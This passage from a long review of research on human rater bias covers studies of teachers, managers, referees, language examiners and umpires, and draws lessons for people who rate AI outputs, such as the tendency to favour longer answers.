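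The experiments with real algorithms suggest that raters would recognise more bias in such a display than in a list of their own scores. But in the correction experiment, the ratings labelled as an algorithm's were really the participant's own, so it is less certain that people would as readily correct ratings that really came from an algorithm.

### Biases that raters are willing to defend

Participants thought race influenced the algorithm's ratings more than their own, but that star ratings influenced both equally. Few people mind admitting that a driver's star rating affected their judgement. Morewedge told Advanced Science News that the algorithm makes people notice influences that threaten their view of themselves, and that most people don't want race to affect their ratings.

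This matters for people who rate AI outputs, because length is probably more like a star rating than like race. A rater may freely admit to preferring a longer answer and say it was more thorough. Attributing the rating to an algorithm would then add little, because the rater already accepts that length had an influence but thinks it was justified. Showing the rater two answers that differ only in padding would be more useful, since the rater can check that the extra words add nothing.

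The result may apply better to biases that raters would be embarrassed to admit, such as scoring an answer higher because it flatters them or shares their politics. *Bias in bias recognition* examined a similar bias, "myside bias", the failure to set aside one's own beliefs when evaluating something. People saw this bias in others but not in themselves. Attributing the ratings to an algorithm could help in such cases, although the experiments with drivers and listings tested only social biases such as racism and sexism.

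Raters may also need to know what to look for. In the hiring experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants could edit scores from a biased algorithm. Those with more positive attitudes towards the people they were assessing appeared more likely to notice the bias and reduce it. If that pattern is general, a display that leaves raters to find the bias themselves would help the most biased raters least. Celiktutan and colleagues avoided this problem by naming the cue, but a tool that showed only a lower number would still have it.

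### Managers who set aside low scores

People who recognise a bias may still not act on a correction, particularly if the corrected rating has unpleasant consequences. Managers, for example, tend to rate their staff leniently, and studies have found that 60–70% of employees typically receive one of the top two ratings. An algorithm could counteract this, but only if managers use its low scores.

Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys tested how managers respond to ratings recommended by an algorithm in *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, a study in *The Accounting Review*. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, 242 experienced managers each evaluated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships. The researchers randomly varied whether the algorithm recommended a high or a low rating,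 and how much control the manager had over it. About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, compared with about 42% when it recommended a low one.

The researchers' supplementary analysis linked managers' avoidance of the low score to worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not to doubts about the algorithm's quality. The employee was imaginary, so the worry may be stronger in real workplaces, where managers have to deliver the bad news and keep working with the person.

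RLHF raters have no such relationship to protect, because a language model won't resent a low score. But they do care about being competent, and a correction implies that they got something wrong. They may look for faults in the corrections they dislike and accept the others without checking, just as the managers questioned low scores and took high ones at face value.

Such selectivity can distort ratings even if every correction is right. Suppose an AI correctly raises half of a rater's scores by 1 point and lowers the other half by 1 point, so that the corrections cancel out on average. If the rater accepts 60% of the increases and 42% of the decreases, as the managers did with high and low scores, the average rating will rise by

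0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.09 points

The shift is small, but if all the raters have the same tendency, it becomes a shared bias. A developer who looked only at the overall acceptance rate, 51% in this example, would miss this bias but could detect it by counting accepted increases and decreases separately.

Managers were more willing to use an algorithm that gave a low rating when they could change how it weighted different parts of the customer feedback, but not when they could adjust the final rating. With control over the weights, 63% used the algorithm despite the low rating, about the same share as for high ratings. The researchers attribute the increase to managers feeling that they understood it. Neither their sense of autonomy nor the time they spent experimenting with the algorithm explained the difference.

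These percentages are imprecise. If the managers were spread evenly over two recommendations and three levels of control, each combination had about 40 people, so a figure such as 63% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Managers who use the algorithm also don't necessarily rate accurately. Those who can change the weights may be able to turn a low score into one they are more comfortable with and then willingly use it.

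The same difficulty would arise if raters of AI outputs could adjust how their ratings are corrected. For example, a developer could let them set how many points the AI subtracts for every 100 extra words. The method would be easy to understand, and raters could point out cases in which the extra words were useful. But raters who are sure that longer answers are better could set the penalty to zero, which would leave their ratings as biased as before. It would be safer to let raters try different penalties and see the results on pairs of answers in which one is padded, while the developer sets the final penalty using a separate measure of quality.

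None of this shows that raters would take criticism better from a person. The managers' experiment, as UNSW BusinessThink describes it, did not compare the algorithm's advice with a human colleague's. In *For Me or Against Me?*, participants reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves from an AI than from a human, because they considered the AI fairer. A rater might likewise react less negatively to being told "your scores favour long answers" by software than by a supervisor. However, those participants were responding to someone else's decision, whereas a rater has to decide whether to change their own judgement. Raters who accept the software's feedback because it seems fair may also accept it when it is wrong.

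## Does learning of one's own bias change the ratings that follow?

Raters who accept that they have a bias may still rate as before. The most direct evidence on whether they change comes from Italian schools, where researchers told teachers how strongly they associated immigrants with negative traits. The grades those teachers gave then shifted in immigrants' favour. Professional basketball referees also appear to have changed their decisions after newspapers reported racial bias in their calls. In both settings, though, teachers and referees who had not been biased may also have changed their judgments, which would have introduced a new error.

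### Teachers who learned their own scores

Teachers in Italian middle schools grade pupils from 3 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark. At the end of the final year, pupils also take national tests, which examiners mark without knowing who took them. *Revealing Stereotypes* (Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, 2024) compared the teachers' grades with the test scores. Among pupils with the same teacher and the same test score, immigrants' grades were 0.10 points lower than natives' on average, and 0.18 points lower among high performers. Part of that gap may reflect skills the national tests miss, such as speaking.

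The researchers measured the teachers' stereotypes with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words. Teachers see names such as Fatima and Francesca and adjectives such as "smart" and "lazy" one at a time, and assign each to the left or right of the screen as fast as they can. Immigrant names share a side with the negative adjectives in some rounds and with the positive ones in others. Teachers who sort faster when immigrant names and negative adjectives share a side get a positive score. About two-thirds of the teachers scored above 0.35, which by convention indicates a moderate to severe negative stereotype.

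Psychologists disagree about what the IAT measures. Critics argue that it predicts behaviour poorly, that scores vary over time, and that a high score may reflect familiarity with a stereotype rather than personal hostility. Alesina and colleagues accept that the test is noisy. Each teacher took it twice, once with male names and once with female names, and the two scores correlated at only 0.28. The link with grading was also weak. Among high-performing immigrants, a one-point rise in the teacher's IAT score was associated with a grade 0.14 points lower, but the 95% interval just includes zero. A second analysis, which adjusted for the small number of pupils per teacher, found a significant link (p = .025).

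The experiment covered 533 teachers of maths and literature in 65 schools. The researchers offered every teacher their result by email, and more than 80% accepted. Teachers in a randomly chosen half of the schools got the offer shortly before they set their January grades, and the others got it within two weeks after. The email described the teacher's association between immigrant names and bad adjectives as "slight", "moderate" or "strong". Teachers didn't know that the researchers could see their grades, so they had little reason to change them just to appear fair.

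In the schools that got the email late, natives' grades averaged 7.03 and immigrants' averaged 6.37. The early offer narrowed this gap by 0.35 points, or roughly half (95% interval about 0.13 to 0.57). Immigrants' grades were about 0.2 points higher in the early schools than in the late ones, and natives' were about 0.15 points lower. In the late schools, 22% of immigrants failed, and the share was about 6 percentage points lower in the early schools.

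This is good evidence that feedback about oneself can change ratings that matter, but weaker evidence of a lasting improvement in judgement. A January grade is normally the average of marks the teacher has already given, rounded up or down at the teacher's discretion, so the teachers may only have rounded differently. Nobody could measure how long the change lasted, because the comparison group had the same information by mid-February. There are also no national tests in January, so the researchers couldn't check whether the new grades were closer to what pupils deserved.

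The size of the effect gives some reason for doubt. The unexplained gap in June grades was about 0.10 points, and the feedback moved January grades by 0.35. Alesina and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because teachers are much more willing to fail pupils in January, when a fail is only a warning. When they converted the January grades to the June scale, the effect shrank to 0.23, which is still more than twice the estimated bias.

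### A personal score or a general warning?

The email could have worked because it was personal, or because it reminded teachers that bias against immigrants exists. Alesina and colleagues ran a second experiment online to separate these explanations. After taking the IAT, all the teachers received a general message about implicit bias in society and the harm it can do to pupils. Half of them, chosen at random by school, also received their own score. About three weeks later, 146 teachers each graded ten short tests. Consultants had written the answers to a known standard, and the researchers had attached immigrant or native names at random. A fair teacher would therefore, on average, give the same grades to tests with immigrant names as to tests with native names.

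This was an unaided test against an independent standard, which makes it more useful to a developer than the January grades.

On average, the personal score added nothing to the general message. Its estimated effect on immigrants' grades relative to natives' was 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.12. But this average conceals two opposite responses. If s is the teacher's IAT score, the fitted gap between immigrants' and natives' grades for answers of equal quality was:

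general message only: gap = 0.42 − 0.43s

general message plus own score: gap = −0.16 + 0.42s

| Teacher's IAT score | Gap after general message only | Gap after own score as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no stereotype) | +0.42 | −0.16 |
| 0.35 | +0.27 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 (the average) | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.26 |
| 1.30 | −0.13 | +0.39 |

A positive number means that the teacher favoured immigrants. Among teachers who received only the general message, those with stronger stereotypes gave immigrants lower relative grades. Among those who also learned their own score, the pattern reversed. Alesina and colleagues conclude that strongly biased teachers ignore a general warning but respond to evidence of their own bias. The bias blind spot makes that explanation plausible. Teachers whose result was worse than they had predicted also responded more, and about 80% of the teachers had underestimated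 their own bias. The researchers could not separate the effect of surprise from that of a high score, because most of the surprised teachers also had high scores.

However, the researchers had wanted a third group that received no message, but couldn't recruit enough teachers during the pandemic. Without that group, nobody knows how the high-scoring teachers would have graded had they received no message, so the claim that the general message had no effect on them is an inference.

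The fitted estimates also cast doubt on whether personal feedback made the most biased teachers fairer. At a score of 1.00, teachers who received only the general message graded the two groups almost equally, while those who had also seen their own score favoured immigrants by about a quarter of a point. Among teachers with no stereotype, the general message seems to have led them to favour immigrants, while those who also learned that they had no stereotype showed no statistically significant gap. On these estimates, the clearest benefit of personal feedback was to reassure teachers who had no stereotype, but the sample is small and straight lines may fit it badly at the extremes.

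### Basketball referees after the headlines of 2007

Unlike the teachers, who had weeks to think about their grades, a basketball referee has to decide in an instant whether a player has committed a foul, which leaves little room for deliberate correction. In May 2007, a front-page *New York Times* article reported that referees in the National Basketball Association (NBA) called more fouls on players of another race. The article drew on *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, a study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers. Star players and the league's commissioner commented publicly on the findings.

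Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, examined what happened next. Their measure doesn't depend on whether Black players commit more fouls or white referees call more. In simplified form, their model is:

fouls per 48 minutes = player's usual rate + referees' usual rates + β · (Black player) · (share of white referees) + other factors

If β is 0.2, replacing an all-Black crew with an all-white one raises Black players' fouls by 0.2 relative to white players' over a full game. A β of zero means the crew's racial mix doesn't affect the gap in fouls between the two groups.

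| Seasons | Extra fouls under a crew of another race | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

Players averaged about 4.5 fouls per 48 minutes, so the original bias was around 4%. The middle row is useful because it covers seasons outside the first study, and if the original result had been due to chance, it would probably have vanished in new data even without publicity.

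The decline is less certain than it looks in the table. The drop from 0.230 to zero has a standard error of 0.130, so its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of almost 0.5 to a very slight rise. In the raw figures, most of the change came from calls on white players by crews with no white referees, and few games had such crews.

Pope and colleagues tested several other explanations. The eleven referees who stopped or greatly reduced their work were no more biased than their colleagues, and the twelve newcomers were no less biased, so turnover is an unlikely explanation. The share of mixed-race crews fell slightly after 2007, whereas a rise could have reduced the bias, since most of it arose when all three referees were of one race. League officials also said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed the referees' training or incentives.

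Pope and colleagues argued from this that individual referees had most likely changed how they made decisions. But the published abstract of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018) also lists pressure from the league and adjustments by players as possible causes, and compares the result to a Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know others are watching. If human raters likewise score more carefully because they are being observed, they may return to old habits once the AI developer stops checking.

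A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the publicity from the effects of other events in the same period. Two months after the headlines, for example, news broke of an FBI investigation into the referee Tim Donaghy over betting on games, which put every referee under suspicion. No American basketball league could serve as a comparison without the publicity, because the coverage was too widespread for any of them to have missed it.

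Later data suggest that the improvement did not last. Pipke (2025) assembled a separate dataset covering 1988 to 2025 and found that the bias was present before the publicity, almost absent from 2007 to 2014, present again from 2015 to 2019, and absent from 2020. Bias was also lower in games played near Black Lives Matter protests. Pipke reads this pattern as consistent with awareness reducing bias, which would mean that people need reminding. The study is a preprint, and the protests coincided with many other events, but a gain that reverses after about seven years would suggest that one round of feedback does not train people permanently.

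Counting called fouls may also miss part of the bias. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2022), in *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, found no racial bias in the fouls referees called, but found that referees overlooked more fouls by players of their own race. In AI ratings, a person might stop giving padded answers extra points but still overlook factual errors in them. A developer who tracked only the relation between length and score could think the problem was solved.

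### When the correction goes too far

Overcorrection means adjusting by more than the size of the bias. If a rater adds b points to long answers and, after feedback, starts subtracting a points, the remaining bias is b − a. The ratings are closer to the truth than before only if a is less than twice b. If the rater had no bias, any adjustment makes the ratings worse.

Suppose half the raters in a pool add 1 point for length and half add nothing. All of them hear that people overrate long answers, and all respond by subtracting 0.7 points. The pool's average bias shrinks from +0.5 to −0.2, but the average size of a rater's error stays at 0.5, because the first group is now 0.3 too high and the second 0.7 too low.

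Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2018) raised this problem in an earlier version of *Revealing Stereotypes*, which analysed maths and literature separately. Maths teachers with stronger stereotypes gave immigrants lower grades than natives with the same test results. The researchers found no such link among literature teachers, yet both groups changed their grading after seeing their stereotype scores. Maths teachers gave immigrants 0.25 points more and natives 0.15 points less, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, an economic research website. The effect in literature was only a little smaller.

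The literature teachers may have been correcting a bias that hadn't affected their grades. But the evidence for that is incomplete, because they too graded immigrants about 0.1 points lower than natives with the same test scores. They may have been unfair in a way the IAT didn't detect, or the national literature test may not have measured well what they were grading. The 2024 version combines the two subjects, repeats the warning and calls for more research.

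Women's basketball provides a clearer case. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) applied the NBA researchers' approach to the WNBA, which had its own referees and a long public commitment to racial equality. They found no racial bias in foul calls from 2004 to 2006. In the four seasons after the NBA headlines, players got fewer fouls when more of the referees were of a different race. Players also got fewer fouls the more their skin tone, measured on a continuous scale, differed from the referees'. The difference was gone from 2011 to 2014.

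The referees had apparently reacted to news about bias in others. As with the NBA, the dates can't prove that the news caused the change, and the WNBA employed only about 30 referees. However, the result fits other evidence that Colombe and colleagues cite. International cricket had replaced local umpires because they favoured the home side. When the pandemic forced it to bring local umpires back, they favoured the visitors. In a 1998 experiment by Kent Harber, white raters judged the content of a poorly written essay more favourably when they thought its author was Black. Those raters had received no feedback, so some people may already be compensating before a correction reaches them.

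For AI ratings, the main lesson is that feedback should go to the raters who show the bias. A general notice that "raters tend to prefer long answers" would also reach careful raters, who might start marking down answers that are long for good reason. The Italian email also described only an association in the teacher's mind, so teachers couldn't work out how many points an immigrant pupil had lost or how far to adjust. A corrected rating shows the amount, so it could limit overcorrection if the estimate behind it is accurate for that rater.

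### Training people to recognise a bias

The teachers and referees received information but no practice in using it. Morewedge, Yoon, Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested more extensive training. Participants either played a computer game or watched an instructional video about three biases. The game showed players how biased their choices had been, explained the biases and gave players practice in avoiding them. One experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes) and the tendency to explain behaviour by character more than circumstances. The other included anchoring.

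The games reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% at both points, which suggests that people can learn something from a general explanation. The games' advantage may come from the personal feedback, but players also had practice and a more engaging task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The follow-up tests also covered the biases named in the training, and participants may have recognised what the questions were meant to measure.

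Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave 290 graduate students training on confirmation bias either before or after they worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the training. Students who trained first were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the case's initial hypothesis. The course timetable, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also measured only one decision, whereas a person who rates AI outputs has to resist the same bias hundreds of times in a row, often when tired.

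### What the successful cases have in common

In every case where behaviour improved, people knew which bias to look for. General performance feedback doesn't seem to be enough. NBA referees were already among the most closely monitored employees when Price and Wolfers found racial bias in their foul calls, and years of reviews had not removed it. A rater told only that their scores are "8% less accurate than average" would also not know which bias to look for.

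The results for personal evidence are more mixed. The referees read about their profession rather than their own calls, and in the online experiment the general message worked as well on average as the personal score. Personal evidence probably matters most for people who wouldn't otherwise believe that the warning applies to them. It also has to concern something they regard as wrong. In the Italian field experiment, teachers who said that immigrants and natives should have equal access to jobs responded more strongly than the rest, presumably because the result conflicted with their values. A rater who would defend a preference for long answers has no such conflict.

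The people who changed could also control their response. A teacher can decide how to round a grade, and even a referee can choose not to call a foul on doubtful contact. Raters of AI outputs have full control over the score they enter but may find it hard to tell how much of their good impression of an answer came from its length. The teachers had a simpler task because they could see which names belonged to immigrants and give those pupils the benefit of the doubt.

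## Does individual feedback make trained examiners less biased?

The Italian teachers could correct themselves by looking at a name, but a language examiner who learns that she undermarks grammar has to judge grammar differently. Testing organisations have given examiners individual reports since at least the 1990s, with figures from a statistical model, as in the proposed loop. After such feedback, examiners usually become more alike in severity. There is less evidence that they lose particular biases, and some examiners get worse.

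### What an examiner's report contains

A typical report has three figures, all from the many-facet Rasch model described earlier. One is the examiner's severity, in logits. Another, called infit, measures consistency:

infit = Σ (actual score − expected score)² / Σ (variance the model expects)

The expected score already allows for the examiner's severity, so a consistently harsh examiner gets a normal infit of about 1. An infit of 1.5 means an examiner's scores vary 50% more than the model predicts. A value far below 1 is also a warning, because it often comes from an examiner who uses only a few points of the scale. Examiners whose infit is outside the accepted range are called misfitting.

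The third figure concerns bias, in the narrow sense of being harsher on one criterion, task or group than on the rest:

z = (severity on that criterion − overall severity) / standard error

If an examiner is 0.9 logits harsher on grammar than she is overall, with a standard error of 0.3, then z is 3. Analysts usually flag anything beyond 2. If she had marked fewer essays, the standard error might be 0.6, and the same harshness would go unflagged because z would be only 1.5.

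Examiners are supposed to adjust their grading, but logits are not points, so many organisers translate the feedback into more familiar terms. For *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* (2020), Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues emailed Swedish primary teachers a bar chart of the average grade each teacher had given, with the recipient's own bar marked. The teachers also learned the official grades and how much of the six-grade scale they had used. The email asked them to consider whether they were strict or lenient and what they should think about in future. On the training day, they graded new recordings alone, opened an envelope with the official grades, and told colleagues what kind of rater they were and what they planned to do about it. The conversation analysis *Rating & reflecting* found that the individual feedback was an important starting point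 for discussions in which teachers gradually revised their thinking.

Some systems give feedback without the model. Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2014) proposed an online tool that lets raters of a Canadian English test used in immigration applications compare their scores with those of experts. This is closer to a corrected rating, because the examiner sees a particular score next to the "right" one.

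A rater may have a good reason for scoring that is flagged as biased. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, which is about people who assess crews, recommends asking raters about their unexpected scores as well as telling them which scores were unexpected.

### Severity, consistency and bias

*Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment* (Huang and Chen, 2022) has the best design among these studies. Huang and Chen randomly assigned 93 native Chinese speakers with no rating experience to receive no feedback, one round or two. Both feedback groups were less extreme in their severity or leniency than the control group. Two rounds also produced less misfit than one.

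The lasting effects are harder to interpret. The group with two rounds of feedback kept its improvement in severity, while the group with one round kept its improvement in misfit. If more feedback taught people more, two rounds should have worked at least as well on both measures. Chance may explain part of the pattern. Because the raters were beginners, the results apply more to new recruits to an AI rating project than to examiners with settled habits.

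Studies of working examiners are smaller and less encouraging. Elder and colleagues (2005) reported positive outcomes in *Individual feedback to enhance rater training*. In *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment*, Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues (2007) had eight raters train themselves online by scoring essays that already had agreed scores. The training did little to reduce bias, and they stressed how much the raters differed in their receptiveness to it. Knoch and colleagues (2007), in *Re-training writing raters online*, compared online with face-to-face retraining for a university's English test. Raters in both groups became more alike in severity, perhaps slightly more so online. Both groups were consistent from the start, though afterwards the online group may have become a little more consistent and the face-to-face group a little less.

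Knoch studied the question again in 2011, following examiners over several rounds of individual reports. The examiners largely welcomed the reports, but Knoch found little sign that the reports changed how they rated. Asking raters whether they like a feedback tool may therefore not show whether it works.

In a study in Iran, 20 English teachers, half of them experienced raters, scored the speech of 300 learners in three batches of 100. Between the first and second batches, the teachers had two training sessions and received individual feedback on their earlier scores. They scored the third batch two months after the second, with no further training.

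| Measure | Before | Just after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between harshest and most lenient rater (logits) | 3.69 | 2.31 | 2.54 |
| Share of score variation due to learners' ability | 45% | 67% | 62% |
| Statistically significant biases | 7 | 3 | 5 |

By the third batch, the raters had kept most of their improvement in severity. Half of the reduction in significant biases had been lost, though the counts are so small that two raters could account for the change. Consistency also improved at first and then slipped, but it stayed better than at the start. None of the declines between the second and third batches was statistically significant, but with only 20 raters this is weak evidence that there was no real decline.

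This study can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the same teachers also had instruction, practice and group discussion, and no comparison group went without feedback. It also used the trainer's own scores as the benchmark. An earlier study by Gillian Wigglesworth, often cited as evidence that feedback reduces bias, has a similar problem because her raters also attended a group training session after receiving their bias reports.

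The individual cases are more worrying than the averages. Some Iranian raters swung from one extreme to the other, including one who went from very lenient to very severe. The researchers suspected that these raters had overgeneralised from the feedback. Experienced raters gained less than new ones, and those who hardly improved tended to be sceptical of the training. The researchers put this down to arrogance or overconfidence, although they conceded that they couldn't show that attitude was the cause. (A sceptic who has already sat through ineffective training might have a point.)

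### Eleven teachers who agreed more and differed more

In the Swedish experiment, eleven teachers graded ten pupils' spoken English in June, received feedback, trained in August, and graded ten performances in September, two of which they had graded before. The results seem to conflict. The intraclass correlation for the overall grade, which here measures how similarly the teachers ranked the pupils, rose from 0.58 to 0.83, but the teachers also differed more in severity, with the standard deviation rising from 0.78 to 1.34 logits.

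Examiners can agree on how pupils rank and still differ in how severely they grade. If one teacher gives three pupils 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 4, 5 and 6, the teachers rank the pupils identically but differ by two grades on each. Training can teach examiners what to look for without teaching them how many points to give for it.

But the rise in severity differences is smaller than it looks. Logits measure distance relative to the randomness in the scores, so when teachers become more consistent, the same gap in grades equals more logits. All eleven teachers graded the same performances, so their plain averages are comparable, and the standard deviation of those averages rose only from 0.45 to 0.49 grades. The rise in agreement is also smaller than it looks, because the official grades in September were more spread out, which makes pupils easier to rank. By a rough calculation, the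 wider spread alone would raise the correlation from 0.58 to about 0.66.

The teachers' severity relative to one another did change. Six of the eleven moved from one side of the group's average to the other. One went from 0.40 grades below the average to 0.49 above it, and another went from 0.35 above to 0.56 below. Sundqvist and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may have changed "too much", which their design could not control for.

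The teacher who had been above the group averaged about 3.75 in June, on a scale where A counts as 6 and F as 1. The official grades for those performances averaged 3.9, so she had been nearly right and her colleagues had been too harsh. In September she averaged 3.40 against an official 3.8. Nobody knows why she changed, but anyone who looked only at the bar chart would have told her that she was lenient, and a developer with no official grades could send only the bar chart. The teachers had the official grades as well, and as a group they moved closer to them. The distance between a teacher's average and the official average shrank from roughly 0.6 to 0.4 grades.

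### Why feedback can lower performance

Psychologists used to assume that feedback nearly always helps. Kluger and DeNisi trace this belief partly to Edward Thorndike, who in the early twentieth century treated praise as a reward that strengthens right responses and criticism as a punishment that weakens wrong ones. On that theory, both should improve performance.

Their own 1996 meta-analysis showed otherwise. It combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who received feedback ahead of about 66% of people who did not. But in more than a third of the cases, feedback lowered performance. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this.

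Kluger and DeNisi proposed that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs a person's attention. It can direct attention to the details of the task, to how hard the person is trying, or to the self, meaning whether they are competent and what others think of them. They found that feedback worked less well the closer it drew attention to the self. The theory was preliminary, and few of the tasks resembled rating essays or AI outputs, so the proportion of cases in which feedback was harmful doesn't reliably predict how often it would harm raters.

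Still, it suggests a problem with the examiner's report, because severity describes the examiner. The Swedish teachers learned to call themselves hawks (severe), doves (lenient) or blackbirds (close to the official grade). The labels made an awkward subject easier to discuss, but a rater who has just learned that she is a hawk may spend the next hour trying to be less severe instead of listening to the pupil. A comment such as "You took off a point for a missing example, and there is one in the second paragraph" is about the answer and gives her something to check.

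Wendler, Leusner and colleagues (2019) heard much the same when they interviewed 36 experienced raters at Educational Testing Service, the company behind the TOEFL, for *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*. The raters found feedback on accuracy useful when it was immediate, short and specific about why a score was wrong. Whether feedback is individual may matter less. In the randomised trial *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, reviewers rated the usefulness of individual feedback at 3.7 out of 5 and of general feedback at 3.5.

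### The right score, or the reason for the wrong one

Psychologists call a corrected rating outcome feedback. A rater who gave a 7, for example, is told that the answer is 5. The alternative is feedback on cue use, which describes how a person weighs the available information. A rater might learn that she adds 0.4 points for every 100 words, regardless of content.

Raters learn little from outcome feedback when the outcome is noisy. A two-point gap between a rater's score and the expert's could mean that the rater is lenient, that she was swayed by length, that she missed a factual error, or that the expert made a mistake. She has to guess what to adjust.

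Adjusting to feedback can make an unbiased rater less accurate. Suppose her scores and the expert's both scatter around the true quality with a standard deviation of 1. After every item, she shifts her general level toward the expert's score by half of the gap between their scores. Her level will then drift up and down in response to random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, and her expected squared error will rise from 1 to 1.67. If she instead adjusts once every 20 items, by half of the average gap, her expected squared error will rise only to 1.03.

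This conflicts with the raters' wish for immediate feedback, and with advice from Knoch's 2011 study, cited in *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, that feedback should follow straight after rating. A sensible compromise is to time the feedback according to the kind of error. If a rater overlooked an invented fact, it makes sense to show her the sentence at once, but an estimate of her severity should wait until there are enough ratings to support it.

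Attali (2020) notes in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* that working raters rarely get immediate feedback because preparing it takes too much effort, and proposes automating part of the job. A language model can now write an explanation for every score in seconds, but a fluent explanation of a wrong correction may be worse for the rater than no explanation.

Researchers have long tested feedback on cue use, mostly with tasks in which people predict a number from several imperfect cues. In a 1989 review, William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor split this feedback into three components: information about the person (the weights they have been using), information about the task (the weights that would give the best predictions), and information about how well the person's judgements match the task, such as how closely their predictions track the outcomes.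 Information about the task seemed to account for most of the benefit, and learning one's own weights added little.

That result matters for the proposal, which relies on showing raters their own bias. Telling a rater "You add 0.4 points per 100 words" may achieve little unless the rater also learns how much weight length deserves on this task. The researchers in the prediction experiments knew the right weights exactly because they had built the task, but an AI developer has to estimate them.

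### Fewer typical errors, lower accuracy

Employers had a similar problem when they trained managers to rate staff. Early courses, known as rater-error training, described patterns common in bad ratings, such as leniency and halo, in which one good impression raises the scores on every criterion. The managers learned to avoid both patterns.

H. John Bernardin and Earl Pence tested such a course in 1980. Trained raters showed less leniency and halo than untrained ones, but were also less accurate. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the course had replaced one habit with another, and subtitled their paper "Creating new response sets and decreasing accuracy".

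Suppose a summary deserves 6 for both accuracy and coherence. A rater who has learned to be suspicious of matching scores gives it 6 and 4, which improves her halo statistic but makes her coherence score 2 points too low. Similarly, a rater who spreads her scores down the scale to avoid leniency will be wrong whenever most of the work is good.

Raters can make the same mistake with length. A rater who sees the correlation between her scores and answer length can bring it to zero by marking down long answers at random.

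Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, compared the error course with one that taught accuracy. She randomly assigned 108 people to one course, the other, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Error training reduced halo but did not reduce leniency or improve accuracy. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and also reduced leniency, though it did not target leniency in the same way. Bernardin and Pence had found that error training lowered accuracy, but it did not do so here, so that harm isn't inevitable.

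Frame-of-reference training has worked better than other approaches. Trainees study what each criterion means and see examples of good, middling and poor performance. They then rate practice cases and compare their scores with expert scores and the reasons for them. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Sylvia Roch and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average.

Feedback is one component of that method. Hauenstein and McCusker (2017), in *Rater training*, examined the method's components and argued that earlier studies had used weak control groups, which made it too easy for the training to appear effective. Compared with a stricter control group, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them increased the gain. This supports the proposed loop more directly than most of the examiner studies do, although these trainees had a shared standard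 for interpreting the feedback.

If people judge by comparison, it is fairly clear why examples should help. Davis (2014) draws on the theory that raters always score a case by comparing it with others they can see or remember, rather than by applying an absolute rule. In his own study of speaking tests, the more proficient raters consulted example responses more often and took longer to decide. This is a correlation, and careful people may both rate better and consult examples more. But the finding is a concern for AI rating projects that pay by the item, because this rewards raters for working quickly.

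Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, notes that researchers have studied training far less for large writing tests than for workplaces. Sata and Karakaya (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Rater Training on Rater Errors*, gave combined frame-of-reference and error training to student teachers in Turkey who were scoring essays. The trained group showed less severity, leniency and halo than the control group, and used the middle of the scale less. But the researchers had removed 12 raters whose first scores didn't fit the statistical model, and another 7 had dropped out, leaving 45 of the original 64. The 12 removed raters were probably the ones who most needed training. A developer can also dismiss erratic raters, but then part of any improvement in the data comes from the dismissals.

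Shared standards can also introduce bias, because raters will absorb whatever the examples have in common. If every model answer in the guidelines is long, careful trainees will conclude that good answers are long, and their ratings will agree closely despite this bias. The examples need to include short answers that score well and padded ones that score badly.

Sometimes the scoring standard itself is flawed. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a study by Claudia Harsch and Guido Martin in which agreement rose after the organisers rewrote the rating scale in light of novice raters' discussions.

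## Did machine checking of every call remove the biases of umpires?

Baseball umpires' calls can be checked against camera recordings of where the ball went, whereas an examiner can always dispute the "right" score for an essay. Major League Baseball has had tracking cameras in every stadium since 2008 and has used the recordings to train and grade its umpires. Umpires became more accurate and more consistent, but their bias towards the home team barely changed. In tennis, and in American baseball since 2026, players can also have a call checked by machine on the spot and overturned if it was wrong. The evidence that this changed which mistakes officials make is clearer than the evidence that it removed their biases.

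### Why umpires are a good test

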